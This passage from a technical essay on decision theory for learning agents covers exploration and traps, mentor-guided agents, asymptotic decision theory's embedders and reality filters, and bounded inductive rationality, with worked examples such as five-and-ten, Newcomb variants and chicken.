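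A similar result holds under the weaker guarantee that the agent is optimal on average over time. In any situation that makes up a lasting share of the agent's time, destruction either happens or stops being available.

Density-zero exploration does not solve this problem, because an agent that risks destruction in each experiment will still eventually be destroyed. This could take a very long time. The 1/*n* rule produces about 14 experiments in a million rounds, and with a 1% risk in each, the agent would have an 87% chance of surviving them all. The theorem does not specify how soon the agent will be destroyed, and this might not happen within a limited lifetime.

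The theorem also doesn't apply to agents that give up the guarantee. One author wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, although he knew he might be missing a great opportunity. A sensible agent has to leave some questions like this unanswered.

### When an experiment is worth its cost

AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment and maximises expected reward, is not asymptotically optimal. It explores only when it expects the value of the information to exceed the immediate loss of reward.

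Suppose a familiar action pays 0.5 every round. With probability *q*, a new action pays 1 every round, and otherwise it pays 0. The agent discounts each round by a factor γ relative to the one before, and measures value so that receiving 1 forever is worth 1. If it tries the new action once and returns to the familiar one after a failure, its expected value is

*q* · 1 + (1 − *q*) · γ · 0.5.

This exceeds 0.5, the value of never trying, when *q* > (1 − γ)/(2 − γ). The new action must have more than a 1 in 11 chance of being better at γ = 0.9, and more than a 1 in 101 chance at γ = 0.99.

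Cohen and colleagues use similar numbers to show how such an agent stops exploring. In their example, the new action might start giving rewards in any round, or never. At first the agent thinks there is a 1 in 4 chance that the rewards start immediately, so trying the action is worth 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875. If it tries the action in round 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the action will ever give rewards is then 1 in 103. Even if the agent assumed that any rewards would start at once, another attempt would be worth at most 0.455. The agent therefore stops trying the action, and won't find out if the rewards start in round 500.

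Now suppose that the experiment also has a probability *r* of being a trap that pays 0 forever. Its value is then

*q* + (1 − *q* − *r*) · γ · 0.5.

With γ = 0.99 and *q* = 5%, the experiment is worthwhile only if *r* is below about 4.1%. As γ approaches 1, the condition becomes *q* > *r*. An ordinary failure matters little to a patient agent, because the agent has many later rounds in which to use what it learned. A trap ruins those rounds too, so patience doesn't make it any less harmful.

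An agent that explores for the value of information can therefore avoid real traps, but a false belief in a trap can also keep it from a good action. Leike and Hutter give an extreme case. If AIXI's prior makes it likely enough that any departure from a fixed list of actions leads to permanently low reward, it follows the list forever. It never observes anything that contradicts this belief, just as nothing contradicts the pessimist's bets in the prediction market. Forced exploration would expose the false belief, but it would also lead the agent into any real traps.

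*Musings on Exploration* suggests that evidence from elsewhere could rule out most false fears. Small nuclear tests in uninhabited places show what a full arsenal would do. If a giant particle accelerator might destroy the universe, experiments at lower energies would probably show signs of the physics involved. A trap with no other evidence would need a special law that applies only to one action, which is unlikely under a prior that favours simple laws. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, replied in a comment that some simple hypotheses predict well for a long time and then mislead the agent at a critical moment, with no warning in its earlier observations.

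Kosoy also pointed out that whether an action counts as a trap depends on how the agent divides up its uncertainty. Suppose action A leads to heaven with probability 70% and to hell otherwise, while action B leads to each with probability 50%. If the probabilities are part of a single hypothesis, A is the better choice. If each outcome belongs to a separate deterministic hypothesis, the agent faces a trap, since it can't find out which hypothesis is true without risking hell. No agent is guaranteed to avoid such a trap, but an agent can still choose well given its beliefs.

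### What a guarantee would have to assume

A learning guarantee for counterfactuals needs to exclude cases where learning is impossible. Demski proposed conditions for permissive causal decision theory but did not prove a theorem from them.

- **No traps.** In the simplest version, the environment has no traps and the agent is almost certain of this. A stronger result would assume nothing about the agent's beliefs and show that if it is patient enough, only a belief in traps can stop it from exploring enough.
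- **Adequate feedback.** The agent must learn enough about how valuable its results are, for instance by receiving a reward every round.
- **No Newcomb-like dependence.** An action's payoff must not depend on which action the agent was going to take, as it does in the repeated Newcomb problem. A stronger result would show that the agent eliminates every hypothesis that experiments can eliminate.
- **A good enough hypothesis.** At least one trader in the market must be able to track how the environment behaves.

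Kosoy described a case that a simple method can handle. Time is divided into episodes, nothing carries over from one episode to the next, and the agent has a finite list of hypotheses. The agent can treat these as the arms of a bandit, a row of slot machines with unknown payoffs. In each episode it picks one hypothesis, follows the corresponding policy, and credits the hypothesis with the reward. The standard algorithm Exp3 does this by choosing arms at random and gradually favouring those that have yielded high rewards. It divides each reward by the probability of having chosen that arm, as Chen and colleagues did with payments to forecasters, so that it can compare rarely chosen arms fairly with the others.

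No mistake in this setting can last beyond the end of its episode. The setting is therefore useful for proving that learning is possible, but it excludes traps by assumption. The algorithm also only compares the rewards from policies it has tried, so it doesn't determine what would have happened under a policy it didn't follow.

### Learning from someone who knows the dangers

If the world has traps and no episodes, an agent can learn about dangerous actions from someone else. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. It sometimes lets a mentor choose the action, and otherwise takes the action it expects to bring the most reward. The more it expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to defer.

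They prove that, in the limit, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and the probability that it defers falls to zero. The probability falls because Mentee's initial uncertainty is finite, so it can gain only a finite amount of information. If it kept deferring with more than some fixed probability, it would gain information without limit. The proof assumes that the environment is computable, that the mentor's policy is among those Mentee considers, and that the agent's planning horizon stays bounded.

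The test of Mentee used a 10 × 10 grid. Some squares gave a reward of 1 with probability 3/4, and others were traps that gave −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 6.7% of steps. The test is small, and the mentor had the knowledge that the other agents lacked, so the result mainly illustrates the theorem.

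Mentee's guarantee covers its reward but not its safety. Its experiments are as safe as its mentor, but when it acts on its own beliefs it may generalise badly and enter a trap that the mentor never demonstrated. Earlier work by Kosoy avoids this problem in simpler environments with finitely many, fully observable states. Her agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor do so. If the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action, the agent's total loss compared with ideal play is finite. In environments that never return to the same state, this rule would leave the agent with no permitted actions.

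These agents learn from actions the mentor takes. A supervisor could also give feedback about actions that nobody takes. Demski has suggested this as a way to correct an agent's counterfactual expectations, but considers this model of feedback unrealistic, though interesting. For traps, the supervisor wouldn't need to estimate the exact reward. A supervisor who knows that an action would destroy something valuable can put an upper limit on how good it could be, even without knowing all its consequences. If that limit is below the value of the agent's current choice, the agent can reject the action without trying it.

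A supervisor could also just approve or disapprove of an action, but an agent that simply follows approval makes less use of its own decision theory and model of the world. Demski also suggests modelling the supervisor as a logical inductor, whose early judgements may be poor but improve with reflection. The agent could then treat early feedback as provisional.

All these proposals require uncorrupted feedback from a supervisor who knows where the traps are. The agent can't check feedback about an action it doesn't take. If a supervisor wrongly reports that the $10 bill is a trap, an agent that believes the report will keep taking the $5.

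## Choosing among models of how the agent sits in its environment

An agent that acts on the most favourable model of its situation would not keep taking the $5 bill for long. If one of its models predicts $10 for the other bill, it takes that bill and learns whether the prediction was right. Asymptotic decision theory (ADT) turns this idea into an algorithm for an agent with a logical inductor. A researcher writing as gallabytes posted the original paper in October 2016. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, from September 2018, restates the algorithm and disputes some earlier beliefs about it.

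### A model with a slot for the agent

The theory represents each counterfactual construction as an embedder, a function that takes a strategy and returns a payoff, possibly with some randomness. An embedder models the whole situation but leaves a slot for the agent that any strategy can fill, so it gives a value even to strategies the agent will never use. In Newcomb's problem, a logical embedder puts the strategy both in the agent's place and in the predictor's calculation, while a physical embedder puts it only in the agent's place, and the predictor still studies the real agent.

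The agent has a finite list of embedders and a finite list of strategies. Write F(*s*) for the payoff that embedder F returns for strategy *s*, U for the payoff the agent really receives, and E for the market's expectation in the current round. Each round then has four steps:

1. For each embedder, put the agent's own program into the slot and compare the expected result with the expected real payoff. Keep the embedder only if |E(F(ADT)) − E(U)| < δ, where δ is a tolerance that shrinks towards zero over the rounds. This test is the reality filter.
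2. For each embedder that remains, find the strategy with the highest expected payoff, *s*_F = argmaxₛ E(F(*s*)). The value E(F(*s*_F)) is the embedder's promise.
3. Select the embedder with the highest promise, and do what its best strategy does.
4. Observe the payoff. The market learns it before the next round, so the next filter uses better prices.

The filter multiplies the promise by a factor that falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as the gap widens, but a sharp cutoff gives nearly the same result.

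Three embedders for the five-and-ten problem show how this works:

| Embedder | Payoff for the $5 bill | Payoff for the $10 bill | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | $5 | $10 | $10 |
| Pessimistic | $5 | $0 | $5 |
| Overoptimistic | $20 | $10 | $20 |

The pessimistic embedder passes the filter as long as the agent takes the $5, but this does no harm, because the agent prefers any embedder with a higher promise. The overoptimistic embedder causes more trouble. An agent that acts on it expects $20, takes the $5 and receives $5, so the filter rejects the embedder. But once the agent goes back to taking the $10, the embedder is right about what the agent does and passes the filter again.

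The market therefore settles on some small probability *x* that the agent takes the $5. Under the overoptimistic embedder, the agent's expected payoff is 20*x* + 10(1 − *x*). The true expected payoff is 5*x* + 10(1 − *x*), so the gap is 15*x*, and the embedder passes only while this gap is below the tolerance. At a tolerance of 15 cents, the agent takes the $5 in roughly one round in a hundred, and less often as the tolerance shrinks. So the agent experiments occasionally without a rule forcing it to, but it tries only actions to which some surviving model assigns a high value.

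### One-boxing without experiments

ADT's main success is on Agent Simulates Predictor, the problem in which yesterday's market is the predictor. An agent that explores at random learns to two-box on this problem.

An ADT agent with the logical embedder compares strategies by inserting each one into the slot. With "always one-box" in the slot, yesterday's market predicts one-boxing and the payoff is about $1,000,000, while with "always two-box" it predicts two-boxing and the payoff is about $1,000. The agent therefore one-boxes, and it never has to learn the payoff from two-boxing when the market predicted one-boxing.

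ADT doesn't need forced exploration to defeat Garrabrant's pessimist, because a bet on what an embedder returns for "always two-box" gets no refund. The embedder is a function, so anyone with enough computing time can run it and settle the bet, whatever the agent did that round. It may be too slow to run before the agent has to choose, but the market can learn to estimate its output.

*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* gives 90% confidence that the agent also succeeds in two related problems. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver rescues someone stranded in the desert only if she predicts that they will pay her once they reach town. In XOR blackmail, an honest predictor sends a letter asking for money only if the recipient either faces a costly disaster or will pay, but not both. But the agent refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. A commenter suggested selecting the strategy early,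 much as Demski's policy selection does, but admitted that there is no canonical way to decide how early.

The claim about Agent Simulates Predictor assumes that the agent learns to use the logical embedder. Suppose the physical embedder is also on the list. If the agent always one-boxed, the physical embedder would return $1,001,000 for two-boxing, because the predictor would still expect the real agent to one-box. This is more than the logical embedder would return. The reality filter can't reject the physical embedder, since the two embedders are identical when the real agent is in the slot.

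So the agent sometimes two-boxes, which lowers the probability *q* that the predictor assigns to one-boxing. The physical promise is 1,000,000*q* + 1,000, which equals the logical promise of 1,000,000 when *q* is 0.999. The agent should therefore end up two-boxing in about one round in a thousand and averaging about $999,001. It does almost as well as an agent that always one-boxes, but not because any payoff has counted as evidence against the physical embedder.

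### The button that always shocks

The agent's optimism is safe only if the list of embedders is finite. For example, suppose a button gives an electric shock every time it is pressed. One embedder predicts a reward of 1 from the first press onwards, another predicts one shock and then a reward of 1 on every later press, another predicts two shocks first, and so on without end. After a thousand shocks, the agent has rejected a thousand embedders, but the one that predicts exactly a thousand shocks has been right so far. It predicts a reward of 1 for the next press, so the agent presses again, and the same thing happens after every shock, so the agent never stops.

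With only ten such embedders, the agent would stop after ten shocks. A commenter suggested keeping the infinite list but penalising more complicated embedders, as some bandit algorithms do. Suppose leaving the button alone gives a reward of 0.5, and the agent deducts 0.01 from the reward an embedder predicts for each shock it places before the first reward. The agent then gives up after about 50 shocks and misses the rewards if they start after the sixtieth, so the size of the penalty determines how many shocks the agent will take before it stops trying.

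The algorithm also treats each choice separately and has no natural way to plan a sequence of choices, as a general environment requires. The original paper's guarantee was narrower still, because it required every embedder to be continuous, so that a small change in a strategy makes only a small change in the payoff. It also required every strategy on the list to converge to a single distribution over actions, and every embedder to converge to a single payoff for such a strategy. Even predicting a sequence of bits did not meet these conditions.

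### The evil box problem

The original paper also claimed that an agent given the right embedder does at least as well in the long run as any strategy on its list. Strategy *a* dominates strategy *b* on embedder F if

lim sup (1/*t*) Σᵢ (Fᵢ(*b*) − Fᵢ(*a*)) ≤ 0,

where the sum runs over rounds 1 to *t*. In words, the average amount by which *b* beats *a* must not stay above zero.

A claim like this can cover only fair problems. The original paper defined a problem as fair if every agent that takes the same action gets the same payoff. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* tests that definition with a problem from a writer called drnickbone.

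An agent may take one of two boxes, one shiny and one blank. The agent would pay $10 for the shiny box as an ornament. Omega, an accurate predictor, works out which box an ADT agent would take and puts $1,000 in the other. The problem counts as fair because anyone who takes the blank box gets whatever is in it. But an agent with another decision theory can reason that the ADT agent will take the shiny box, since it expects no money either way, and so collect $1,000 from the blank one.

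Now put the problem in embedder form, with the strategies "take the blank box" and "take the shiny box". Omega's prediction is about the agent itself, so it doesn't change with the strategy in the slot. Let *p* be the market's probability that the agent takes the shiny box. The blank box is worth 1000*p*, and the shiny one is worth 10 + 1000(1 − *p*). If either looked better, the agent would take it more often and make it worse, so *p* moves to the point where

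1000*p* = 10 + 1000(1 − *p*),

which gives *p* = 0.505. Each box then seems to be worth $505. But the agent never finds the $1,000. It gets only the ornament, in 50.5% of rounds, for an average of $5.05.

The 2018 post instead gives $502.50 and $5.025, from a probability of 50.25%. Those numbers don't balance the equation, because at that probability the blank box is worth $502.50 and the shiny one $507.50, so the agent would take the shiny box more often. They would be right if the ornament were worth $5 in the equation. The error doesn't affect the argument, since "always take the blank box" still averages about a hundred times what the agent earns.

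More feedback wouldn't help this agent. After every round it can calculate what the other box held, which is always $1,000. Its estimates for the two constant strategies are accurate, but it loses because Omega's prediction depends on how the agent uses them. The buyer in the adversarial offer was in the same position.

The evil problem may refute less than the post first suggested. A commenter pointed out that the original paper defines the agent as the limit as a parameter ε goes to zero. That limit may not be computable, in which case no embedder can contain a copy of the agent for Omega to study. The post's writer agreed that the evil problem refutes only the 2018 version.

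But the original proof fails even without a hostile predictor. It assumes that if two strategies have the same expected payoff, a mixture of them behaves like either one. Suppose an agent is rewarded for making the same move as an opponent who always uses the agent's own probabilities. "Always left" and "always right" each earn 1. The original agent divides its probability equally between tied strategies, so it and its opponent each go left half the time. They match in only half the rounds, and the agent earns 0.5. The commenter accepted the error but thought that some similar proof might still work.

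The 2018 post then tries a stricter definition of a fair problem. An embedder F is regret-free if, for every other embedder G, the agent optimising for F does at least as well in F, in the long run, as an agent optimising for G would:

lim inf [E(F(*s*_F)) − E(F(*s*_G))] ≥ 0.

The evil problem fails this test. An agent that wrongly believed its world rewards taking the blank box would always take it and average $505. The problem passes if Omega instead predicts whoever is choosing, because every decision theory then gets either $0 or $10. According to the post, the definition is biased because it still counts as fair some problems that punish other decision theories. Defining regret separately for each agent removes the bias, but a simple agent could then call almost any game unfair to it.

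### Two copies in a game of chicken

People set ADT aside for some time because they believed that it crashes when it plays chicken against an exact copy of itself. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each either swerves or goes straight. In the 2018 post, a driver gets 0.8 for swerving, 1 for going straight while the other swerves, and 0 for a crash.

The original case against the agent is in *Where does ADT Go Wrong?*, an earlier post, which considers three embedders:

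| Embedder | What the other driver does |
|---|---|
| Copy | Uses whatever strategy is in the slot |
| Spoofer | Is an ADT agent that expects to face the strategy in the slot |
| Delusion | Is an ADT agent that expects to face another ADT agent, whatever is in the slot |

If "always go straight" is in the spoofer's slot, the other driver learns that it faces someone who never swerves, so it swerves. The spoofer's promise is therefore 1, compared with 0.8 for the copy embedder. According to the post, all three embedders reproduce the real game when the real agent is in the slot, so all three pass the filter. The agent then selects the spoofer and goes straight, its copy does the same, and they crash.

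On this account each agent behaves as though it moved first. The post puts the blame on the filter, which tests an embedder on the agent's own program and never on the strategy the agent ends up using. A commenter proposed requiring

E(F(π)) = E(F(ADT)) = E(U),

where π is the strategy that the agent selects with F. The spoofer would fail, because F(π) is 1 and the real payoff is 0. But the post expected any such repair to cost the agent its success in Agent Simulates Predictor. The agent one-boxes there because it assumes that it will get what a reliable one-boxer gets, and a more realistic agent would see that two-boxing adds $1,000 in the round at hand.

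*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* argues that the predicted crash came from a mistake in the analysis. The other driver in the spoofer has only one embedder, the one in which it faces the strategy in the slot, while the real opponent has all three. Suppose the agent settled on going straight. With the agent in the slot, the spoofer's other driver would learn to swerve and the spoofer would return 1. The real agent would keep crashing and getting 0, so the filter would reject the spoofer. Under the other two embedders, swerving is better against a driver who goes straight, so the agent would swerve, which contradicts the assumption.

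In the comments, a reader defended a different spoofer that responds to the program in the slot and not just to its behaviour. If the program is the agent's own, this spoofer reproduces the real game exactly and always passes the filter. If it is a simple program that always goes straight, the other driver swerves. The reply was that the original paper's continuity condition forbids this, because two programs that come to behave alike must get the same payoff. The reader agreed and concluded that the answer depends on whether the agent may consider discontinuous embedders. Either way, the original proof of optimality could not cover that version of chicken.

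### Random moves and a new crash

The rebuttal showed only that the agent doesn't go straight in every round. The same post made the stronger conjecture that if every embedder on the list is regret-free, the agent eventually does as well as the best response to any embedder that keeps passing the filter. A single wrong embedder can't stay clearly ahead of the true one, because a trader could make unlimited money by betting against the wrong embedder's promise. The attempted proof broke down for cases where several embedders are nearly tied, as happens in the game of chicken.

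Drop the spoofer and let the agent swerve at random. A strategy that swerves with probability *s*, playing against an independent copy of itself, earns

0.8*s* + (1 − *s*)*s*,

which is highest at *s* = 0.9, where it is 0.81. So an agent that relies on the copy embedder swerves 90% of the time.

But if it does this predictably, the delusion embedder assigns 0.9 to going straight, because the other driver swerves 90% of the time regardless. The agent then switches to the delusion embedder. If it predictably relies on that embedder, it goes straight whenever the other driver is more than 80% likely to swerve and swerves whenever the chance is lower. Both moves are then worth 0.8, which is less than 0.81, so the agent switches back.

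The market can't predict which embedder the agent will use, so the two promises must be about equal. If the agent uses the copy embedder with probability *r* and goes straight the rest of the time, its opponent swerves with probability 0.9*r*. The delusion embedder's promise is also 0.9*r*, which equals 0.81 when *r* is 0.9. But the two drivers run the same program and pick the same embedder each round. In 90% of rounds they both use the copy embedder and average 0.81. In the other 10% they both go straight and crash, so the overall average is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729.

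Both embedders have a promise of 0.81, but the agent gets 0.729 forever. The reality filter rejects neither, because each returns 0.729 when the agent itself is in the slot. The September post could not show that the delusion embedder is regret-free. It expressed only moderate confidence that this mixture is the only stable one, and a suspicion that the conjecture was false.

### The revised filter

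*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018), published a month later, accepts the game of chicken as a counterexample and changes the filter. (EDT and CDT are evidential and causal decision theory.) It attributes the problem to a gap between two estimates. Putting "go straight" into the delusion embedder gives an estimate of 0.81. Putting the agent itself in and counting only the rounds in which it uses the delusion embedder gives 0, because its copy also goes straight in those rounds.

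The second estimate is a conditional expectation, and it is the better forecast of what the agent will get. But the agent can't simply replace the first with the second, because a trader like the pessimist could then stop it from ever trying an embedder. The solution is to multiply each error by the probability that the agent uses the embedder in question. Writing P(G) for the market's probability that the agent uses embedder G in the current round, an embedder F now has to pass two tests:

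Σ_G P(G) · |E(F(ADT) | agent uses G) − E(U | agent uses G)| < δ

P(F) · |E(F(*s*_F)) − E(F(ADT) | agent uses F)| < δ

The first test is a stricter reality filter. It checks each embedder the agent is likely to use, whereas the old filter compared overall averages, in which errors could cancel. The second test requires counterfactual and conditional expectations to agree, as they must to avoid Demski's Dutch book, but only for embedders the agent uses. Embedders it never uses pass automatically, so they keep the benefit of the doubt that made forced exploration unnecessary.

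In chicken, the delusion embedder's weighted error is 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081, so it fails if the tolerance is any lower. The agent can then use it only rarely enough to keep the error within the tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.009, the agent can use it in about 1% of rounds, and the agent's average rises to about 0.80.

The post proves a theorem about this agent. Suppose some embedder F on its list meets four conditions:

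1. The market learns the agent's payoffs. The average difference between E(U) and U goes to zero.
2. The market learns what the best response to F earns in F. The average difference between E(F(*s*_F)) and F(*s*_F) goes to zero.
3. F passes the revised reality filter in the limit.
4. F passes the second test in the limit.

Then the agent has sublinear regret compared with an agent that always makes the best response to F:

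lim sup (1/*t*) Σᵢ (Fᵢ(*s*_F) − Uᵢ) ≤ 0.

The total shortfall may keep growing, but more slowly than the number of rounds. For instance, a shortfall of 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million would be consistent with the theorem, because the average shortfall per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

The proof concerns the embedders that the agent has a real chance of using. If one of them clearly failed a test while F passed with a worthwhile promise, the agent's rule would not select the failing one, and a trader could profit by betting against its selection. In a logical inductor this can happen only finitely often. If F's promise is close to zero, there is little to regret. In the remaining rounds, all the likely embedders pass. Each must promise at least as much as F, or the agent wouldn't select it. Because the selected embedder passed its tests, the agent receives about what that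 embedder promises, and therefore at least about what F promises.

The second condition excludes environments that too rarely reveal what F's best response would have earned. The first condition is easier to accept, because each payoff is promptly revealed to the market. The post argues that the first condition would hold automatically if traders knew their own worst possible losses, since they could then size their bets to exploit any lasting error.

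### Longer lists of hypotheses

A finite list has to contain an adequate embedder from the start. A list that grew over time might eventually include every computable environment of a reasonable kind, but *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* describes several obstacles to extending the proof.

One step of the proof combines bets on all the embedders, which is allowed only if the total number of shares stays bounded. Another step requires a trader to make at least a fixed profit each time the agent uses a failing embedder. As the list of embedders grows, the probability of each one can shrink, and the profit shrinks with it, so the trader's total gain might be finite.

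The tolerance is a tighter constraint. Small errors add up across the list, so the number of embedders multiplied by the tolerance has to go to zero. If the agent adds one embedder per round, by round 1,000,000 the tolerance must be well below one in a million. But the market's estimates for the true embedder are never perfect, so a tolerance that shrinks too quickly would reject the true embedder along with the false ones.

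The post describes this last point as the largest obstacle. The true embedder's error goes to zero on a finite list, although the post says the proof was not checked carefully. No one knows how quickly the error goes to zero, and the rate might be too slow for any program to compute. The theorem's third condition therefore assumes something the agent's designer has no known way to arrange.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, a later paper on a different framework, relaxes the requirement that the true environment be among the hypotheses. Each hypothesis assigns every decision a set of probability distributions over outcomes, and an adversary may choose among them in each round. The true environment only has to stay within the set. The framework concerns bandits and reinforcement learning, and nobody has used it to repair the theorem about embedders.

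### What passing the filter leaves open

The original reality filter tests each embedder on a single input, the agent as it is. Two embedders can agree on that input and differ by any amount on every other strategy, as the copy and delusion embedders do in chicken and the physical and logical embedders do in Newcomb's problem. The agent then uses whichever of the two predicts the higher payoff at the time.

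In Demski's repeated Newcomb problem, the logical promise is $10 and the physical promise is 10*p* + 1, where *p* is the probability that the agent one-boxes. They are equal at *p* = 0.9, so under the original filter the agent would one-box 90% of the time.

The revised tests change this because they also compare the payoff expected under an embedder with the payoff the agent gets by using it. When the agent relies on the physical embedder and two-boxes, the perfect predictor has foreseen it and the agent gets $1 instead of nearly $11. The agent can then use the physical embedder only very rarely. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the physical embedder yields its expected payoff but the logical embedder yields less. The predictor can't tell which embedder the agent will use in a given round, so one-boxing pays $1,000,000*q* instead of the full million. At *q* = 0.999 the shortfall is only $1,000,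 but once the tolerance is below that, the agent uses the logical embedder less, *q* falls, and the shortfall grows.

| Problem | One-boxing under the original filter | One-boxing under the revised tests |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated Newcomb, perfect predictor | 90% | Nearly 100% |
| Agent Simulates Predictor | 99.9% | Nearly 0% |

So the repaired agent does lose its main success, as *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* expected, at least when both embedders are on the list. In both rows the revised agent follows conditional expectation, because the second test requires it. The payoffs select the logical embedder in one problem and the physical embedder in the other, but only under a test that someone chose beforehand.

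The theorem still holds in Agent Simulates Predictor, where it guarantees that the agent does as well as the best response to the physical embedder, which is to two-box for about $1,000. A commenter on the October post argued more generally that doing nearly as well as the best response to an embedder is worthwhile only if that response is a good strategy, and in Newcomb's problem it can be two-boxing.

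The same commenter knew of no example in which the revised agent does better than an ordinary logical inductor agent. The market's own conditional expectations for each action, written as an embedder, always pass both tests. Any other embedder that passes while in regular use must agree with them about the action it recommends. It can differ only about the actions it doesn't recommend, so its promise can't be higher than theirs. The revised agent still has one advantage over an inductor agent that never explores, since it will try the $10 bill because of a promise alone.

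Only part of the new reality filter is needed for the theorem, and the October post notes that a single test would do:

P(F) · |E(F(*s*_F)) − E(U | agent uses F)| < δ.

This test compares the payoff an embedder predicts with the payoff the agent receives when it uses that embedder. Using the test alone discards some evidence, because it no longer checks what an embedder predicts for rounds in which the agent uses a different one. It also ignores the values F assigns to strategies it ranks below the top one, so replacing those values with arbitrary lower numbers would not change whether the embedder passes.

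## Testing promises of reward instead of counterfactuals

If an agent judges a model only by the payoff the model predicts for its top recommendation, the agent doesn't need the model's predictions for other actions. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), hypotheses omit those predictions, and each specifies only one action and its reward per round.

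In each round, the agent faces a finite set of options, takes one and receives a reward between 0 and 1. Theories of bandit problems usually assume that every option has a reward in every round, whether or not the agent takes it. Oesterheld and colleagues define a reward only for the option the agent takes. In a podcast interview, Oesterheld told Filan (2023) that there might not be a fact about what reward another option would have given.

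### Promises, records and coverage

In each round *t*, every hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward *h*ₜ for taking it. The agent also chooses an option, estimates its reward as *e*ₜ, and receives a reward *r*ₜ. The hypotheses might be all the programs that run within some time limit.

The agent's cumulative overestimation after *T* rounds is

L_T = Σ (*e*ₜ − *r*ₜ), summed over rounds 1 to *T*.

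The agent must not overestimate on average, which means that L_T / *T* must not stay above any positive number in the long run. This requirement is weak on its own, because an agent that always estimates 0 meets it no matter what it does.

The second requirement concerns hypotheses that promise more than the agent expects to get. The agent rejects a hypothesis in any round when *h*ₜ > *e*ₜ. A test set *M* for the hypothesis is a set of rounds in which the agent took the recommended option. The hypothesis's record on those rounds is

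ℓ_T = Σ (*r*ₜ − *h*ₜ), summed over the rounds in *M* up to *T*.

A record of −10 means the tests have yielded 10 less reward in total than the hypothesis promised. The agent covers the hypothesis if it rejects the hypothesis only finitely many times, or if the record in the rejection rounds falls without limit. A boundedly rational inductive agent is one that doesn't overestimate and covers every hypothesis on its list.

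The two requirements together solve the five-and-ten problem. Let the $5 give a reward of 0.5 and the $10 a reward of 1, and suppose the agent always takes the $5 and estimates 0.5. A hypothesis that recommends the $10 and promises 1 promises more than the agent's estimate in every round. The agent may keep rejecting this hypothesis only if tests drive its record down, but every test gives the promised reward of 1, so the record stays at 0. The agent must therefore raise its estimate to 1 in all but finitely many rounds. To avoid overestimating, it must then take the $10 in nearly all of them.

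Garrabrant's pessimist would have no effect on this agent. A hypothesis that promises 0 for the $10 can't lower the agent's estimate or stop the agent from testing one that promises more, and there is no shared price to hold down.

### A bet on distant digits of π

Suppose that in round *t* the agent can take a sure payment or bet on the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π. The bet pays 1 if the digit is 1 and 0 otherwise. By round 100, the digit is about 10³⁰ places along. Standard Bayesian theory's only recommendation is to calculate the digit and choose accordingly. But the digits look random to anyone who can't calculate them, so the sensible policy is to bet when the sure payment is below 0.5. If the payment alternates between 0.3 and 0.6, this policy averages (0.5 + 0.6)/2 = 0.55.

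The rule against overestimating doesn't lead the agent to this policy. The agent could bet every time and alternate between estimates of 0 and 1, which are right on average.

If we add a hypothesis that always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount, its record is 0 on any test set, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times. The agent's estimates must therefore be at least 0.3 and 0.6 in nearly all rounds, and its average reward at least 0.45. The agent could still meet these bounds by always taking the sure payment.

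We next add a hypothesis that always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent tests it 1,000 times, it can expect about 500 ones, for a record of about 500 − 490 = +10, and the record keeps growing with further tests. The agent must therefore estimate at least 0.49 in nearly every round. Other hypotheses promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, which raises the lowest acceptable estimate to 0.5. The agent must now average at least 0.55, which it can do only by betting at 0.3 and taking the 0.6 in nearly all rounds.

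These promises have to be slightly below 0.5. If a promise were exactly 0.5, its record would drift up and down by chance, and the agent could reject the hypothesis repeatedly during long runs of zeros. A promise of 0.7 would have a record of about −200 after 1,000 tests, so the agent may reject that hypothesis forever. This assumes the agent can't pick test rounds by guessing the digits in advance.

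### An option that pays only if the agent leaves it

The simplified adversarial offer removes the purchase price from Oesterheld and Conitzer's earlier offer. Option 0 pays 0.5. Option 1 pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this same choice, takes option 0, and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent that knows every logical truth can't choose consistently. If it knows that it will take option 0, then option 1 is worth 1 and it should take that instead. If it knows that it will take option 1, then option 1 is worth 0, so it should take option 0.

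Suppose the agent takes option 0. By the rules of the problem, option 1 was worth 1 in that round. Under the construction from physical causation, which holds the program's output fixed, option 1 would have yielded 1.

A hypothesis based on this truth recommends option 1 and promises 1. Whenever the agent follows it, the program outputs option 1 and the reward is 0. After ten tests, the record is −10. The agent may therefore reject this hypothesis forever, although the counterfactual is true in every round in which the agent rejects it. Another hypothesis recommends option 0 and promises 0.5, and its promise always holds. To cover this second hypothesis without overestimating, the agent must average at least 0.5, which it can do only by taking option 0 in nearly every round.

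Regret, the usual standard for bandit problems, instead favors alternating between the options over always taking option 0, even though alternating earns half as much. An agent's regret is the extra reward it would have earned by always taking the best single option, assuming each option's value in each round stayed the same. If the agent always takes option 0, it earns 0.5 a round, but option 1 was worth 1 every round, so its regret is 0.5 a round. If it alternates, it earns 0.25 a round, and either option would have averaged 0.5, so its regret is 0.25 a round.

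An agent can bring its average regret to zero if it chooses at random and the environment can't predict the result. Oesterheld and colleagues are reluctant to base a theory of choice on this. They also use a version of Newcomb's problem to show that low regret can mean low reward. If the agent takes the first option with probability *p*, that option is worth 1/4 + *p*/2, and the second is worth *p*/4 more. Always taking the first option earns 0.75 with a regret of 0.25, while always taking the second earns 0.25 with no regret. A deterministic agent that tests promises finds that it gets 0.75 whenever it takes the first option and 0.25 whenever it takes the second, so it learns to take the first.

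### An auction for the right to be tested

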